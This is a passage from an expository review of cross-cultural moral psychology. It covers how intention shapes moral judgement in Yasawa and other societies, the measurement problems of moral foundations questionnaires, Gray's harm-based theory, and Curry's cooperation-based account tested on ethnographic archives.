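| Punishment for a deliberate violation | 0.39 more | 1.18 more | 0.40 more |
| Punishment for a failed attempt | 0.15 less | 0.55 more | 0.46 more |

Yasawans were the only group to judge accidents more harshly than failed attempts, as the opacity explanation predicts. But they did not ignore intention, since they judged deliberate violations more harshly than accidents. Indo-Fijians separated accidents from deliberate violations about twice as sharply as North Americans did when rating badness, and the North American gap on punishment was almost the same as the Yasawan one, which makes it harder to place Westerners at one extreme. These comparisons are tentative because people in different places may use a rating scale differently.

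In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, published by Cognition and Culture, the anthropologist Dan Sperber had raised a more serious doubt about the scale. Yasawans gave mild ratings to every act in the 2016 data, and Sperber suspected they pointed to the middle of the scale because they thought it proper. He also objected that the theft story involved strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. McNamara's results largely resolve the first doubt, since her Yasawan participants gave clearly different ratings to harmless acts, accidents and deliberate violations.

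Yasawans may not have fully believed, however, that the accidents in the stories were accidental. Asked whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident, they gave answers that averaged close to the middle of the scale, more than a point further from "by accident" than the other groups' answers. McNamara and colleagues suggest that Yasawans may be reluctant to accept that anything happens by accident, and mention local beliefs that sorcery can cause illness and death. Someone who condemns an accident because she suspects a hidden purpose behind it is still responding to intention, so she may disagree with a North American only about what happened.

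In a second experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them before judging each story. In some sessions, the Yasawans answered about ancestor spirits instead. After listing thoughts, Yasawans judged failed attempts 0.76 points worse and 0.97 points more deserving of punishment than after listing actions. The Canadians' judgements did not change significantly. McNamara and colleagues infer that Yasawans can readily take intentions into account, but that their norms make intentions less salient.

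Another possible explanation is that the questions reminded the Yasawan participants, who were all Protestants, that a wicked wish can be a sin in itself. The questions also covered whether God rewards or punishes people for their thoughts. Such a reminder would explain why the Yasawans became harsher about failed attempts but no more lenient about accidents. If they had simply paid more attention to intentions, both judgements should have changed.

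### Kinship and shared liability

Curtin and colleagues explain the variation by "kinship intensity", which is how far family ties organise people's lives through practices such as cousin marriage, clans and shared land. They give three reasons why people in kin-based societies might rely less on intentions:

- People already know one another's obligations and allies, so they gain little by working out what a potential partner is thinking.
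- Disputes about intention can set clans against each other. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, both clans may agree that he did it but never agree on whether he meant to. A rule that considers only the death avoids the argument.
- Strong kinship sharpens the line between insiders and outsiders, and people may not bother to consider what outsiders intended.

To test the theory, the researchers asked an ethnographer at each of the ten sites to describe local kinship, and coders who did not know the hypothesis scored the answers. The researchers then reanalysed the 2016 judgements. At sites with more intense kinship, the gap between judgements of high-intent and low-intent acts was smaller for theft (a standardised coefficient of −0.53), physical harm (−0.30) and poisoning (−0.22). For the food taboo, the coefficient was −0.11 and not significant.

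This result is less independent than it may look, because it relies on the same judgements that first revealed the variation. It also covers only ten societies, and Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa differ from the other eight in many ways besides kinship, including schooling and formal courts. Barrett and colleagues had suggested that rules about intention might become more elaborate in large societies, where third parties settle disputes by explicit standards of evidence. The Hadza are also an awkward case for the theory. Mobile foragers tend to have looser kinship than farmers, yet intention made little or no difference to how the Hadza judged theft and poisoning.

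Curtin and colleagues also searched ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability, which means holding people responsible for an outcome whatever they intended. Of the 38 societies with enough information, 16 clearly had such norms, 10 were intermediate and 12 did not have them. Strict liability was somewhat more common where kinship was more intense, but the estimate was so imprecise that there may be no relationship. Three-quarters of the cases concerned a death, so they provide little evidence about lesser wrongs.

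Some of these societies still took intention into account. The Northern Paiute of the western United States demanded payment for accidental killings, which the researchers counted as strict liability, but they were more willing to accept payment for an accident than for a murder. Among the Eastern Toraja of Indonesia, whom the researchers classed as intermediate, a man fishing at night mistook his companion's leg for an eel and cut it. The companion bled to death, and the man paid two buffaloes. The companion's relatives might have demanded the man's life, but the ethnographers knew of no case in which anyone had accepted such a demand after an accident.

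A penalty can seem to ignore intention when it actually reflects a belief about the facts. In some Igbo communities in Nigeria, the penalty for accidental killing was the same as for murder. People there believed that a man who killed by accident must already have committed some abominable act against the earth deity, so they did not think he was innocent.

### Barrett and Saxe on context

In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue that people everywhere can use mental states in moral judgement and do so on some occasions but not others. They reject the idea that each society has a general level of concern with mental states. Several features of the occasion seem to have similar effects on this use of mental states across societies.

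Intentions tend to matter more for theft and injury than for taboos about sex and food. Many people in Madagascar believe that incest causes crops to fail and children to die, even if the couple did not know they were related. But Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people there understand the role of intention well, both in other wrongs and in incest. If someone breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident, an apology and a replacement are enough, but breaking it on purpose leads to a village assembly and punitive damages.

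The food taboo in the 2016 study is weaker evidence for this pattern. The story in Los Angeles was about a man eating dog meat, which participants rated as roughly neutral whether or not he knew what he was eating, so they saw little wrongdoing for his ignorance to excuse.

People pay less attention to individual intentions when they hold a group liable. This applies to companies as well as clans. American students thought a truck driver's accident with a cyclist involved greater liability if he was driving for business.

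A community may judge an accident in order to compensate the victim, without accusing anyone of malice. Village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea can order payments for accidents and first offences, and the payer's family and community usually contribute. Repeat offenders get less help, and serious cases go to formal courts that require evidence of intent. Americans similarly think accident victims should be compensated even if nobody meant any harm, but reserve punitive damages for conduct such as reckless indifference. A clan's payment after a death may therefore be more like an insurance payment than a criminal punishment.

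Barrett and Saxe also interpret opacity norms differently from McNamara. Among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, people in legal disputes insist that only God knows why someone acted. But Ku Waru parents talk to their children about lying and deceit much more than North American parents do. The Ku Waru may refuse to speculate about motives because they know how easily people hide them.

Circumstances unrelated to intention can also affect judgements. For example, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people condemn distant wrongs less than local ones.

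Going by the variance estimates from the 2016 data, culture, context and the combination of the two contributed about equally to differences in the use of intention. The effect of intention varied about as much between offences as between societies (variances of 0.25 and 0.26). In a separate model, Barrett and colleagues estimated the three-way interaction between intention, offence and society, which measures whether societies use intentions for different offences, at 0.23. Barrett and Saxe conclude that context matters much more than culture, also citing the interaction between offence and society, which at 0.64 was more than twice as large as either of the first two variances. This part of their argument is less convincing, because that interaction measures how severely each society judges each offence, regardless of what the person who committed it intended.

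### What would count against the contextual view

The clearest counterexample to a universal role for intention would be a society whose members always judged accidents and deliberate acts alike, even in situations where people elsewhere consider intention. Researchers could ask, for example, about a competent adult who injures a neighbour, and make clear that the question is about blame, not compensation. Yasawa was the only candidate in the 2016 data, and McNamara's first experiment ruled it out. People in all ten societies have now distinguished high from low intent in at least some of their judgements.

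The view would also be in doubt if societies shared no pattern in when they considered intentions. For example, people in one society might excuse accidental breaches of food taboos but not accidental thefts, while people in another did the opposite. A third test would measure how much people consider intentions in a dozen or more situations in each society. If a single score for each society predicted judgements in new situations better than the type of situation did, Barrett and Saxe would be wrong about where most of the variation lies.

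Such tests would be fair only if researchers classified the occasions in advance. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may consider it reckless to put anything into a well, and so may refuse to excuse an accidental poisoning. This is plausible, but a defender could explain away almost any result by saying that local people saw the act as more dangerous. Researchers could prevent this by asking participants how dangerous they thought the act was before telling them what the man intended.

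### Feature, weight or occasion

People across cultures seem to consider intention in moral judgement. In McNamara's second experiment, Yasawans separated accidents from deliberate violations more sharply than the Canadian students did when deciding on punishment (by 0.90 to 1.13 points, compared with 0.41 to 0.67). In every society that researchers have examined closely, whether people consider intention depends on the occasion, and much of the apparent indifference to intention comes from a few special occasions, particularly payments after a death.

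Societies also seem to differ in how much weight they give intention in the same situation. The best evidence is that Yasawans and North Americans ranked accidents and failed attempts in opposite orders. In the first experiment, this could be because participants doubted that the accidents were really accidental, but in the second, the researchers controlled for how intentional each participant thought the act was. After listing actions, Yasawans still judged accidents 0.51 points worse than failed attempts, while Canadians judged failed attempts 0.64 points worse than accidents.

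That weight can change, whereas a parameter in a moral grammar would be fixed. After answering a few questions about thoughts, the Yasawans no longer judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts, and they considered failed attempts more deserving of punishment.

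## Moral foundations theory and the attempt to measure it everywhere

Trolley dilemmas and stories about accidents mostly concern physical harm. In many societies people also treat eating, sex, dress and respect for elders as moral matters, even when nobody gets hurt. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed moral foundations theory to explain why such concerns recur around the world and why societies differ over them. They also wrote questionnaires to measure these concerns, and researchers have now used them in dozens of countries.

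### Turiel and Shweder on the boundary of morality

In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that children distinguish two kinds of rule. Conventional rules, such as hanging up a coat or not chewing gum in class, depend on a particular social setting. Moral rules concern harm, rights and justice, and hold everywhere. Hurting another child would still be wrong even if a head teacher, a parent or God ordered it. *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* (Sachdeva, Singh and Medin, 2011) reports Turiel's finding that children as young as three make this distinction. He thought they did so by imagining the victim's pain, since breaking a conventional rule, such as leaving a coat on the floor, has no victim.

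Tests in other countries gave mixed results. Korean kindergarten children recognised that moral rules were more general than conventional ones and depended less on authority, but considered it impermissible to break either kind. Colombian children thought both kinds depended equally on authority, perhaps because the researchers questioned them at school, where teachers could punish them for breaking either.

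The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues challenged Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules after fieldwork in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar. Brahmins there considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because they believed that death brought pollution. Shweder's group doubted that the town had any purely conventional rules, though a Western visitor might call these customs. Shweder later described three ethics: autonomy, which covers harm, rights and justice; community, which covers duty and rank; and divinity, which covers purity and the sacred. On this view, Turiel had mistaken the ethic of autonomy for the whole of morality.

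The Brahmin example alone does not refute Turiel. If the mourners believed that a haircut would injure the dead man's soul, they were condemning a harm and differed from the visitor only in their beliefs about souls.

In a 1993 study, Haidt, Koller and Dias tried to write stories in which no one was harmed. In one story, someone cleans a toilet with the national flag. In another, a man buys a chicken from a supermarket, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it. The researchers recruited people of high and low social status from Recife and Porto Alegre in Brazil and from Philadelphia.

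In both countries, high-status participants saw the disrespectful acts as different in kind from moral wrongs such as hitting someone, while low-status participants judged them just as morally bad. Comparing only national averages would have hidden this class difference. The study supports Shweder's claim that many people moralise more than harm and justice, but participants may have imagined harms that the stories left out, as some may have done with Haidt's story about incest.

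### What "innate" means in the theory

In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) proposed that a few innate intuitions underlie all this variety. To identify them, they compared five works by social scientists, two on human universals, two on cultural differences and one on other primates. They listed the situations that people or chimpanzees reportedly judge good or bad, and counted how many of the works mentioned each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity for other reasons, suggesting it evolved to protect people from microbes and parasites. This was a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but five works are a small sample, and they did not hold purity to the same test as the others.

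They compared moral intuitions to fears. People easily learn to fear snakes and spiders, but it is very hard to teach them to fear flowers. Evolution has prepared the mind to learn some fears and not others, and cultures can strengthen or weaken the prepared ones. They called moral intuitions "innate" in this sense, and did not mean that babies know moral rules. In later versions of the theory, the mind is organised before experience and then revised by it. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, describe the innate part as an initial draft that cultural learning develops. This view is closest to the model of innate biases that Sripada describes, and leaves much more to upbringing than Mikhail's fixed rules do.

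Haidt and Joseph described each intuition as the output of a mental module, a fast, automatic process that evolved to respond to certain situations, which they called its proper domain. For the suffering module, this is the distress of one's own children. The module's actual domain is everything that now triggers it, including baby seals and cartoon characters. Because actual domains depend on learning, they can differ greatly between cultures. Racists can teach children to be cruel by triggering the modules for purity and reciprocity, presenting a group as dirty or as cheats, and Hitler presented the Jews as both.

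Cultures can also give the modules different weights. Haidt and Joseph found that American liberals relied mainly on suffering and reciprocity, while conservatives and American Muslims also valued authority and purity. A single virtue can rest on different modules, as with honour, which may mean integrity (reciprocity), chivalry (hierarchy) or chastity (purity). Cultures also combine virtues differently. The Arabic term *hamasa*, for instance, covers fighting bravely, bearing hardship patiently, refusing to give up on revenge, protecting weaker people and standing up to powerful ones.

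The theory allows for so many sources of variation that it is compatible with almost any custom, so customs alone cannot confirm it. Haidt and Joseph offer a different kind of evidence: American students feel flashes of disgust at stories about eating a dead pet dog, then struggle to justify their disapproval. Haidt and Joseph take this as a sign that the purity module still works in people whose culture no longer supports a morality of purity. But these students grew up in a country where many people still moralise the body, so they may have learned the reaction without learning a justification for it.

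### The changing list of foundations

| Concern | Essay of 2004 | First questionnaire | Second questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Suffering | Care | Care |
| Fair dealing | Reciprocity | Fairness | Equality and proportionality |
| Rank and tradition | Hierarchy | Authority | Authority |
| Belonging to a group | Mentioned in a note as a likely fifth module | Loyalty | Loyalty |
| Contamination | Purity | Purity | Purity |

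Haidt and his colleagues later called these intuitions foundations and set out five criteria for adding one to the list. People must commonly apply the concern when judging others' conduct, and violations must trigger automatic feelings. The concern must be widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal. There must also be evidence that people are innately prepared to learn it, and an evolutionary explanation of why they are.

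The founders of the theory have always insisted that morality has more than one foundation, but they have not insisted on a fixed number. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) mentions liberty, honour and ownership as further candidates, and a rival theory bases its list on types of cooperation. An open list is sensible while the evidence is incomplete, but it makes moral foundations theory hard to refute, just as unspecified parameters do for moral grammar.

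Fairness was split into equality and proportionality because critics said the original theory neglected equality, and because there was evidence that people use more than one standard of fairness. Suppose two women pick apples, and one picks twice as many as the other. Under equality they would get the same pay, while under proportionality the one who picked more would get double. Two people could both call fairness very important but disagree about which of these is fair. Someone can also want both to reward merit and to have less inequality in society, so the two standards are not opposite ends of one scale.

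### How equal foundations can produce unequal averages

Researchers cannot observe a person's concern for authority directly. They ask people to rate several statements, and assume that a hidden quantity, which statisticians call a factor, influences all the answers:

answer = intercept + loading × foundation + error

The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose score on the foundation is zero. The loading is how much the answer rises for each extra unit of the foundation. Error covers everything else that affects the answer and averages to zero over many people.

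Suppose people in two countries rate the statement "Children should obey their parents". In both countries, the average concern for authority is 2 and the loading is 1. In the first country the intercept is 1, so the average answer is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. In the second, teachers make children recite the statement every morning, so people agree with it more readily whatever they think of authority in general. The intercept there is 1.8, so the average answer is 3.8. Anyone who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that people in the second country cared more about authority. Even if their concern fell to 1.5, their average answer would be 3.3, still higher than in the first country.

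Differences in loadings can mislead in the same way. If the second country had an intercept of 1 but a loading of 0.6, its average answer would be 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2, and its people would seem to care less.

Measurement invariance has three main levels, each of which includes the one before:

- **Configural invariance** means that the same statements belong to the same factors in every country.
- **Metric invariance** means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as how closely purity goes with religiosity in each country.
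- **Scalar invariance** means that the intercepts are also equal. Researchers can then compare countries' average scores.

Even scalar invariance does not rule out every bias. If the loadings were equal and people in one country rated every statement about authority higher by the same amount, this would appear in the model as greater concern for authority. Invariance tests mainly detect statements that behave differently from the others on the same scale.

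Few questionnaires meet the strictest standard, scalar invariance. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications and found no personality instrument that fully met it across cultures. Wild and colleagues report that some psychologists consider scalar invariance essential for comparing averages, while others think the lower levels are often enough. The level needed depends on the purpose. A researcher needs scalar invariance to rank Ghana and Germany on purity, but not to study whether religious Ghanaians care more about purity than other Ghanaians.

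### Opposite conclusions about the first questionnaire

Jesse Graham, Haidt and their colleagues published the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2011. Participants rated how relevant various concerns were to their moral thinking, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. They also rated their agreement with statements, including one that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. Graham's group found that participants from Asia were more concerned about loyalty and purity than Western participants were, and only very slightly more concerned about the other three foundations. But all these participants had found an American academic website and answered in English.

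Later researchers had trouble with the questionnaire. Psychologists often use Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistent the answers on a scale are, and usually want a value of at least 0.70. Musa and colleagues cite values for the first questionnaire ranging from 0.24 for loyalty to 0.69 for fairness. When Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared Iran with the United States, the questionnaire failed at all three levels of invariance. Some statements were hard to translate, such as one that called acts wrong because they were "unnatural". In the American answers, care and fairness formed one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity formed another, with no connection between the two. In the Iranian answers, all five foundations formed a single dense network.

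Two large studies then reached apparently opposite conclusions, although both used the same 20-question short form of the questionnaire. Doğruyol and colleagues, in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), analysed data from 30 societies, both WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD. They found the same five factors in both groups and concluded that there are at least five moralities. Iurino and Saucier tested the questionnaire with students in 27 countries and concluded that the five-factor model did not generalise.

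Iurino and Saucier divided their countries at random into three sets of nine, each covering most major world regions. In all nine countries of the first set, the standard model estimated at least one correlation between two foundations at more than 1, which is impossible. This usually means that the model has too many factors for the data. They then pooled those countries and looked for a better way to group the questions. Only 10 of the 20 questions were most strongly related to the foundation they were supposed to measure. The revised model ran without such problems in six of the nine countries in the second set, but only two of the nine in the third.

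The conclusions probably differ mainly because Doğruyol and colleagues compared two large groups of cultures, while Iurino and Saucier first tested countries one at a time. Pooling countries can hide a model's failure in some of them. Suppose authority and purity correlate at 1 in one country, where people do not distinguish them at all, and at 0.6 in another. If the samples and averages are otherwise similar, the pooled correlation will be about 0.8. Five factors will then seem to fit both countries, even though the first has only four.

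Iurino and Saucier also had less data for each estimate, with 139 to 411 participants per country, and small samples can produce impossible correlations by chance. They had to present the questions in a fixed order, which may have made neighbouring answers more alike. But other researchers had better results with different questionnaires in the same survey. One, on general beliefs about how the world works, gave impossible results in only two countries. An international team developed that questionnaire from the outset, whereas Graham's group developed theirs mainly with Americans.

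The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Doğruyol and colleagues also found that the loadings differed between the two groups of cultures, so the questionnaire had configural but not metric invariance. Neither study therefore justified ranking countries by average score. Doğruyol's result does suggest that the five concerns are recognisable well beyond the West, at least when researchers average over many countries.

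### A second questionnaire

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, replaced the old questions and divided fairness into equality and proportionality. They cut an initial 116 statements to 90, 71, 50 and finally 36, six for each foundation, testing them along the way on people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. Participants now rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5.

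The main study covered 3,902 people in 19 populations. The six-factor model fitted well, with a comparative fit index of 0.979. This index approaches 1 as a model improves on one in which the answers are unrelated, and researchers usually look for at least 0.95. Atari and colleagues checked whether populations were comparable with a method called alignment, which allows some loadings and intercepts to differ. This standard is more realistic than full scalar invariance, but weaker. They also found that the relationships between foundations varied, with different foundations central in different populations.

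The good fit partly reflects how the researchers built the questionnaire. They decided on six foundations in advance and discarded statements that did not fit them, including some that fit poorly in only one country. The result shows that researchers can write 36 statements that people in many countries sort in roughly the same way, but not that people would come up with these six concerns if asked what they consider right and wrong. The participants were also a selected group. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that they were "educated enough to complete the surveys online".

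*The immorality of too much money* (Trager and Atari, 2025) reports results from 4,351 people in 20 nations. Average alpha ranged from 0.86 for care to 0.72 for purity, a clear improvement on the first questionnaire. Alpha for purity fell below 0.70 in seven nations, including Japan, Saudi Arabia, France and Nigeria, so the weakness appears in both Western and non-Western countries. A high alpha in two countries does not show that their averages are comparable, because people can answer consistently within each country while the intercepts differ between countries.

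The 2025 paper seems to describe mostly the same people as the main study of 2023 in more detail, so these figures are probably not an independent confirmation. Apart from the 449 Americans, its sample had 3,902 participants from 19 other nations, exactly the number in the main 2023 study. Trager and Atari also say that their data came from a larger survey reported elsewhere.

Trager and Atari asked people whether having too much money is wrong and compared them with others in their own country, so their main finding does not depend on comparing national averages of the foundations. People who cared more about equality condemned excessive wealth more, with an expected difference of 0.33 standard deviations for each standard deviation of equality, although some of the equality statements are themselves about economic inequality. The effect of purity was much smaller, at 0.07, but remained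 after the researchers controlled for religiosity, political views and the other foundations.

Independent tests of the second questionnaire have partly supported it. According to Wild and colleagues, a Turkish study found the six factors, while a study in the United States and Britain found that loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's country were separate. Musa and colleagues plan to test a German translation on about 1,200 people, but their paper is a protocol written before they collected any data.

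### Trainee teachers in Ghana

Wild and colleagues reanalysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers at a Ghanaian university, who completed the second questionnaire on paper in English. The six-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.980, almost the same as in the 19 populations. But a one-factor model reached 0.956, which also passes the usual threshold, though the model narrowly failed on another measure of fit. Six factors described the answers better than one, but a high index was not enough to establish six distinct concerns.

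Moral foundations theory also groups the foundations into two broader orientations. "Individualising" foundations protect individuals, and "binding" foundations hold groups together. In the second questionnaire, care and equality are individualising and the other four are binding. In Ghana, the two orientations had an estimated correlation of 0.97, so they were almost indistinguishable. Every foundation except equality was closely tied to its orientation, with a loading above 0.90. These figures imply a correlation of at least 0.79 between care and authority (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.90). Equality's loading was only 0.41, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 at most with any other foundation.

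The trainee teachers may hold a morality in which caring for people, obeying elders and supporting the community belong together. Wild and colleagues note that the ethics of the Akan, Ghana's largest ethnic group, emphasises becoming a person through relationships with others. However, a habit of giving high answers could produce a similar pattern. On the scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.31 for authority, 4.30 for loyalty and 4.20 for care, but only 3.28 for equality. Someone who wants to appear decent might claim to value the first three without distinguishing between them.

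Purity was again the least reliable scale, with an alpha of 0.58. Wild and colleagues cite a review that identified nine meanings of purity, so the statements may not all be about the same thing. The trainees came from one university, where they were easy to recruit, so the results cannot represent Ghana as a whole.

### Gray's theory of perceived harm

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues think that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm. *The Moral Domain* (2025), a handbook chapter, presents this theory as a combination of Turiel's view that harm drives judgements of right and wrong and Haidt's view that these judgements are intuitive and vary between cultures. On this view, moral judgements vary because people differ in what they perceive as harmful. Someone who condemns cleaning a toilet with the flag may see harm to the nation or to its dead soldiers, and someone who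 condemns impurity may see harm to the soul.

The theory fits the beliefs about incest in Madagascar, since people who expect incest to ruin the crops can condemn it as harmful without a separate purity foundation. Gray and Jonathan Keeney also argued in 2015 that researchers had chosen strange stories to represent purity. People who hear the story about the chicken, for instance, may be reacting to its oddness rather than its impurity.

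Graham replied that this explained away real differences in moral judgement, and he and Haidt have continued to defend the view that morality has several foundations. They can point out that a correlation between seeing harm and condemning an act does not show which comes first. According to Haidt, people often condemn an act intuitively and then look for reasons, so they might imagine a victim to justify their condemnation. Gray answers that people also perceive harm intuitively, so the perception need not come later. To settle this, experimenters would have to change how harmful people believe an act is and see whether their condemnation changed too.

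Trager and Atari's data give some support to the pluralists. Purity predicted condemnation of excessive wealth, but care did not after the researchers controlled for the other foundations. In a follow-up with 315 Americans, people with higher purity scores were also more critical of having too much happiness, knowledge or health, and excessive happiness has no obvious victim. Gray could reply that the participants thought excess harms the person who has it. He could also object that the care scale measures compassion, not how much harm people perceive in a particular act.

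That reply shows the main weakness of the harm theory. If harm includes damage to a soul, a nation or a tradition, almost any act that people condemn will count as harmful, and the theory will be of little use in predicting which acts they condemn. The theory is informative only if perceived harm can be measured separately from the judgement that an act is wrong. The two theories would then make different predictions. If the Brahmin mourners came to believe that a haircut could not hurt anyone, living or dead, Gray would expect them to stop condemning it, while Haidt would expect many of them to continue.

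### Would a stable structure show that the foundations are innate?

If a future questionnaire had full scalar invariance in every country, this would be strong evidence that people everywhere organise their answers in the same way, but it would not show that evolution had prepared them to. Questions about chess openings would probably form a factor wherever people play chess, because people who know one opening tend to know others, yet nobody is born knowing them. Nearly everyone has had parents or other carers, and most people who answer questionnaires have been to school. These shared experiences could produce an authority factor in every country without any module for hierarchy. Researchers have also found something like the foundations inside language models, which have no evolved instincts.

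Factor analysis can also miss what is most likely to be innate, because it relies on differences between people. If everyone condemned torturing babies equally strongly, their answers would not vary, and no statistical method could find a factor in them.

An unstable structure would not refute the theory either, because Haidt and Joseph expect cultures to attach their modules to different things. The same statement could trigger concerns about purity in one country and authority in another. The failures that Iurino and Saucier reported are therefore serious evidence against using the questionnaire to compare countries, but only weak evidence against innate preparedness. Surveys mainly test one of the five criteria for a foundation, which is whether a concern is widespread.

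Preparedness is a claim about learning, so experiments on learning would test it better. Haidt and Joseph doubt that any upbringing could teach children to love all people equally, or to defer to those who are smaller, younger or weaker than themselves. Raising children this way as an experiment would be unethical, but experimenters could teach children invented rules for a game, with the same amount of practice and reward for each rule. If children in very different societies learned to defer to the strongest player much faster than to the weakest, that would be evidence of preparedness for hierarchy. The children would need to be very young, because older ones have spent years obeying people bigger than themselves.

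## Rules of cooperation and whom they cover

Haidt and Joseph drew their list of foundations from earlier books about human and chimpanzee behaviour. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry derives a rival list from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He argues that morality is a collection of evolved and invented solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. People everywhere live in families and groups, exchange favours and quarrel over things they cannot all have. If Curry is right, people everywhere should also approve of the behaviour that solves these problems.

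### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, list seven kinds of behaviour that people in every society should consider good.

| Problem | Behaviour that people should consider good |
|---|---|
| Relatives share genes, so helping them can spread one's own | Helping kin |
| People gain by acting together but must coordinate | Helping one's group |
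| Someone may accept a benefit and give nothing back | Returning favours and avenging injuries |
| Rivals can avoid a fight if each shows how strong he is | Being brave |
| The weaker rival must then give way | Deferring to superiors |
| Rivals want something that they could divide | Dividing it fairly |
| Rivals want something that one of them already holds | Respecting possession |

The last four all settle conflicts, and the hawk-dove game from evolutionary biology shows the reasoning. Suppose two women reach a fruit tree. The fruit is worth 4 units to each, and an injury is worth −6. If both fight, each is equally likely to get the fruit or get hurt, so each can expect (4 − 6) ÷ 2 = −1. If only one will fight, she gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If neither will fight, they share the fruit and get 2 each.

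Sharing is not stable, because a woman who expects the other to hold back can get 4 by fighting. Constant fighting is not stable either, because a woman who fights back loses 1 on average, while one who backs down loses nothing. Without a rule, the equilibrium is for people to fight two-thirds of the time. Fighting and backing down then each yield an average of only two-thirds of a unit.

Now suppose that whoever arrives first keeps the tree. If each woman is first half the time, each gets an average of 2, three times as much as before. Neither can gain by breaking the rule. A latecomer who fights can expect −1 instead of 0, and a first-comer who backs down gets 2 instead of 4.

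The opposite rule, that the latecomer takes the tree, would work equally well in this game, and so would a rule that the taller woman takes it. The game explains why people would benefit from having some rule, but not why they would settle on respect for possession. For that, Curry and colleagues also rely on observational evidence, such as that many animals defer to whoever holds a resource first.

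The theory also doesn't settle how much of morality is innate. Curry and colleagues count instincts, intuitions, inventions and institutions all as solutions to problems of cooperation. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom complained that they made no specific claims about which parts were learned. They replied that their theory is about what morality is for, but that they can derive predictions about the mind from it. One is that people's values about family, property and the other areas of cooperation will vary independently. If they also assume that at least some of the psychology behind morality is innate, they expect several separate adaptations instead of one general device for learning norms.

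### Sixty societies

The researchers tested their prediction on the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies that professional anthropologists have indexed by subject, paragraph by paragraph. They used a standard sample of 60 societies from six world regions, chosen partly to reduce the problem of societies borrowing from one another. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

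Curry and colleagues collected the paragraphs indexed under ethics or norms and searched for others by keyword. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 works, the oldest from 1704. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and decided whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They also counted condemnation of the opposite behaviour, so a remark that people despise cowards was evidence that they value bravery.

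A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was good for property (0.75) but poor for fairness (0.14) because the third reader counted any praise of sharing as fairness, while the other two counted only the division of something in dispute. The three discussed their differences until they agreed.

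Curry and colleagues found 962 observations of how people morally judged cooperative behaviour, and 961 of the judgements were positive. The exception was an ethnographer's report that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft, because it showed that the thief was dominant and unafraid of other people's aggression. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property. Curry and colleagues conclude that admiration for dominance had overridden respect for property in this case.

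Their theory allows for such exceptions. Under the theory, people condemn a cooperative behaviour only when it gets in the way of some greater cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another to rob a bank. But the researchers did not specify in advance how to tell which cooperation is greater, and it is hard to see what greater cooperation a Chuuk thief promotes.

The near-unanimity also covers only the cases where the researchers found a judgement to code. Sixty societies and seven behaviours make 420 combinations, and they found a positive judgement for 264 of them and nothing either way for the other 156. They argue that fuller ethnographies would fill many of these gaps, because they found more of the seven behaviours in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. The correlation was 0.43, which on its own would account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how many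 behaviours they found.

### Word counts from 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies. They listed words and phrases for each kind of behaviour, such as "alliance" and "shared fate" for group loyalty and "split the difference" for fairness. A program then calculated what percentage of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs came from each list.

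The researchers checked the program's results against the earlier coding by hand. Human readers had found approval of helping kin in 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs. The program picked out 110 of these but also 469 others, so fewer than a fifth of its positive results were correct. It gave the right answer for about 80 per cent of all paragraphs, compared with 94 per cent for a program that never found approval in any of them.

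| Behaviour | 60 societies, read by people | Same 60, word counts | All 256, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect for property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The program overestimated the frequency of six of the seven behaviours, although the figures for bravery are not strictly comparable because the list for bravery also covered generosity. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably made similar errors in the other 196 societies, so the true frequencies there should be close to those in the original 60. This is plausible, but nobody has checked it by coding the additional paragraphs by hand.

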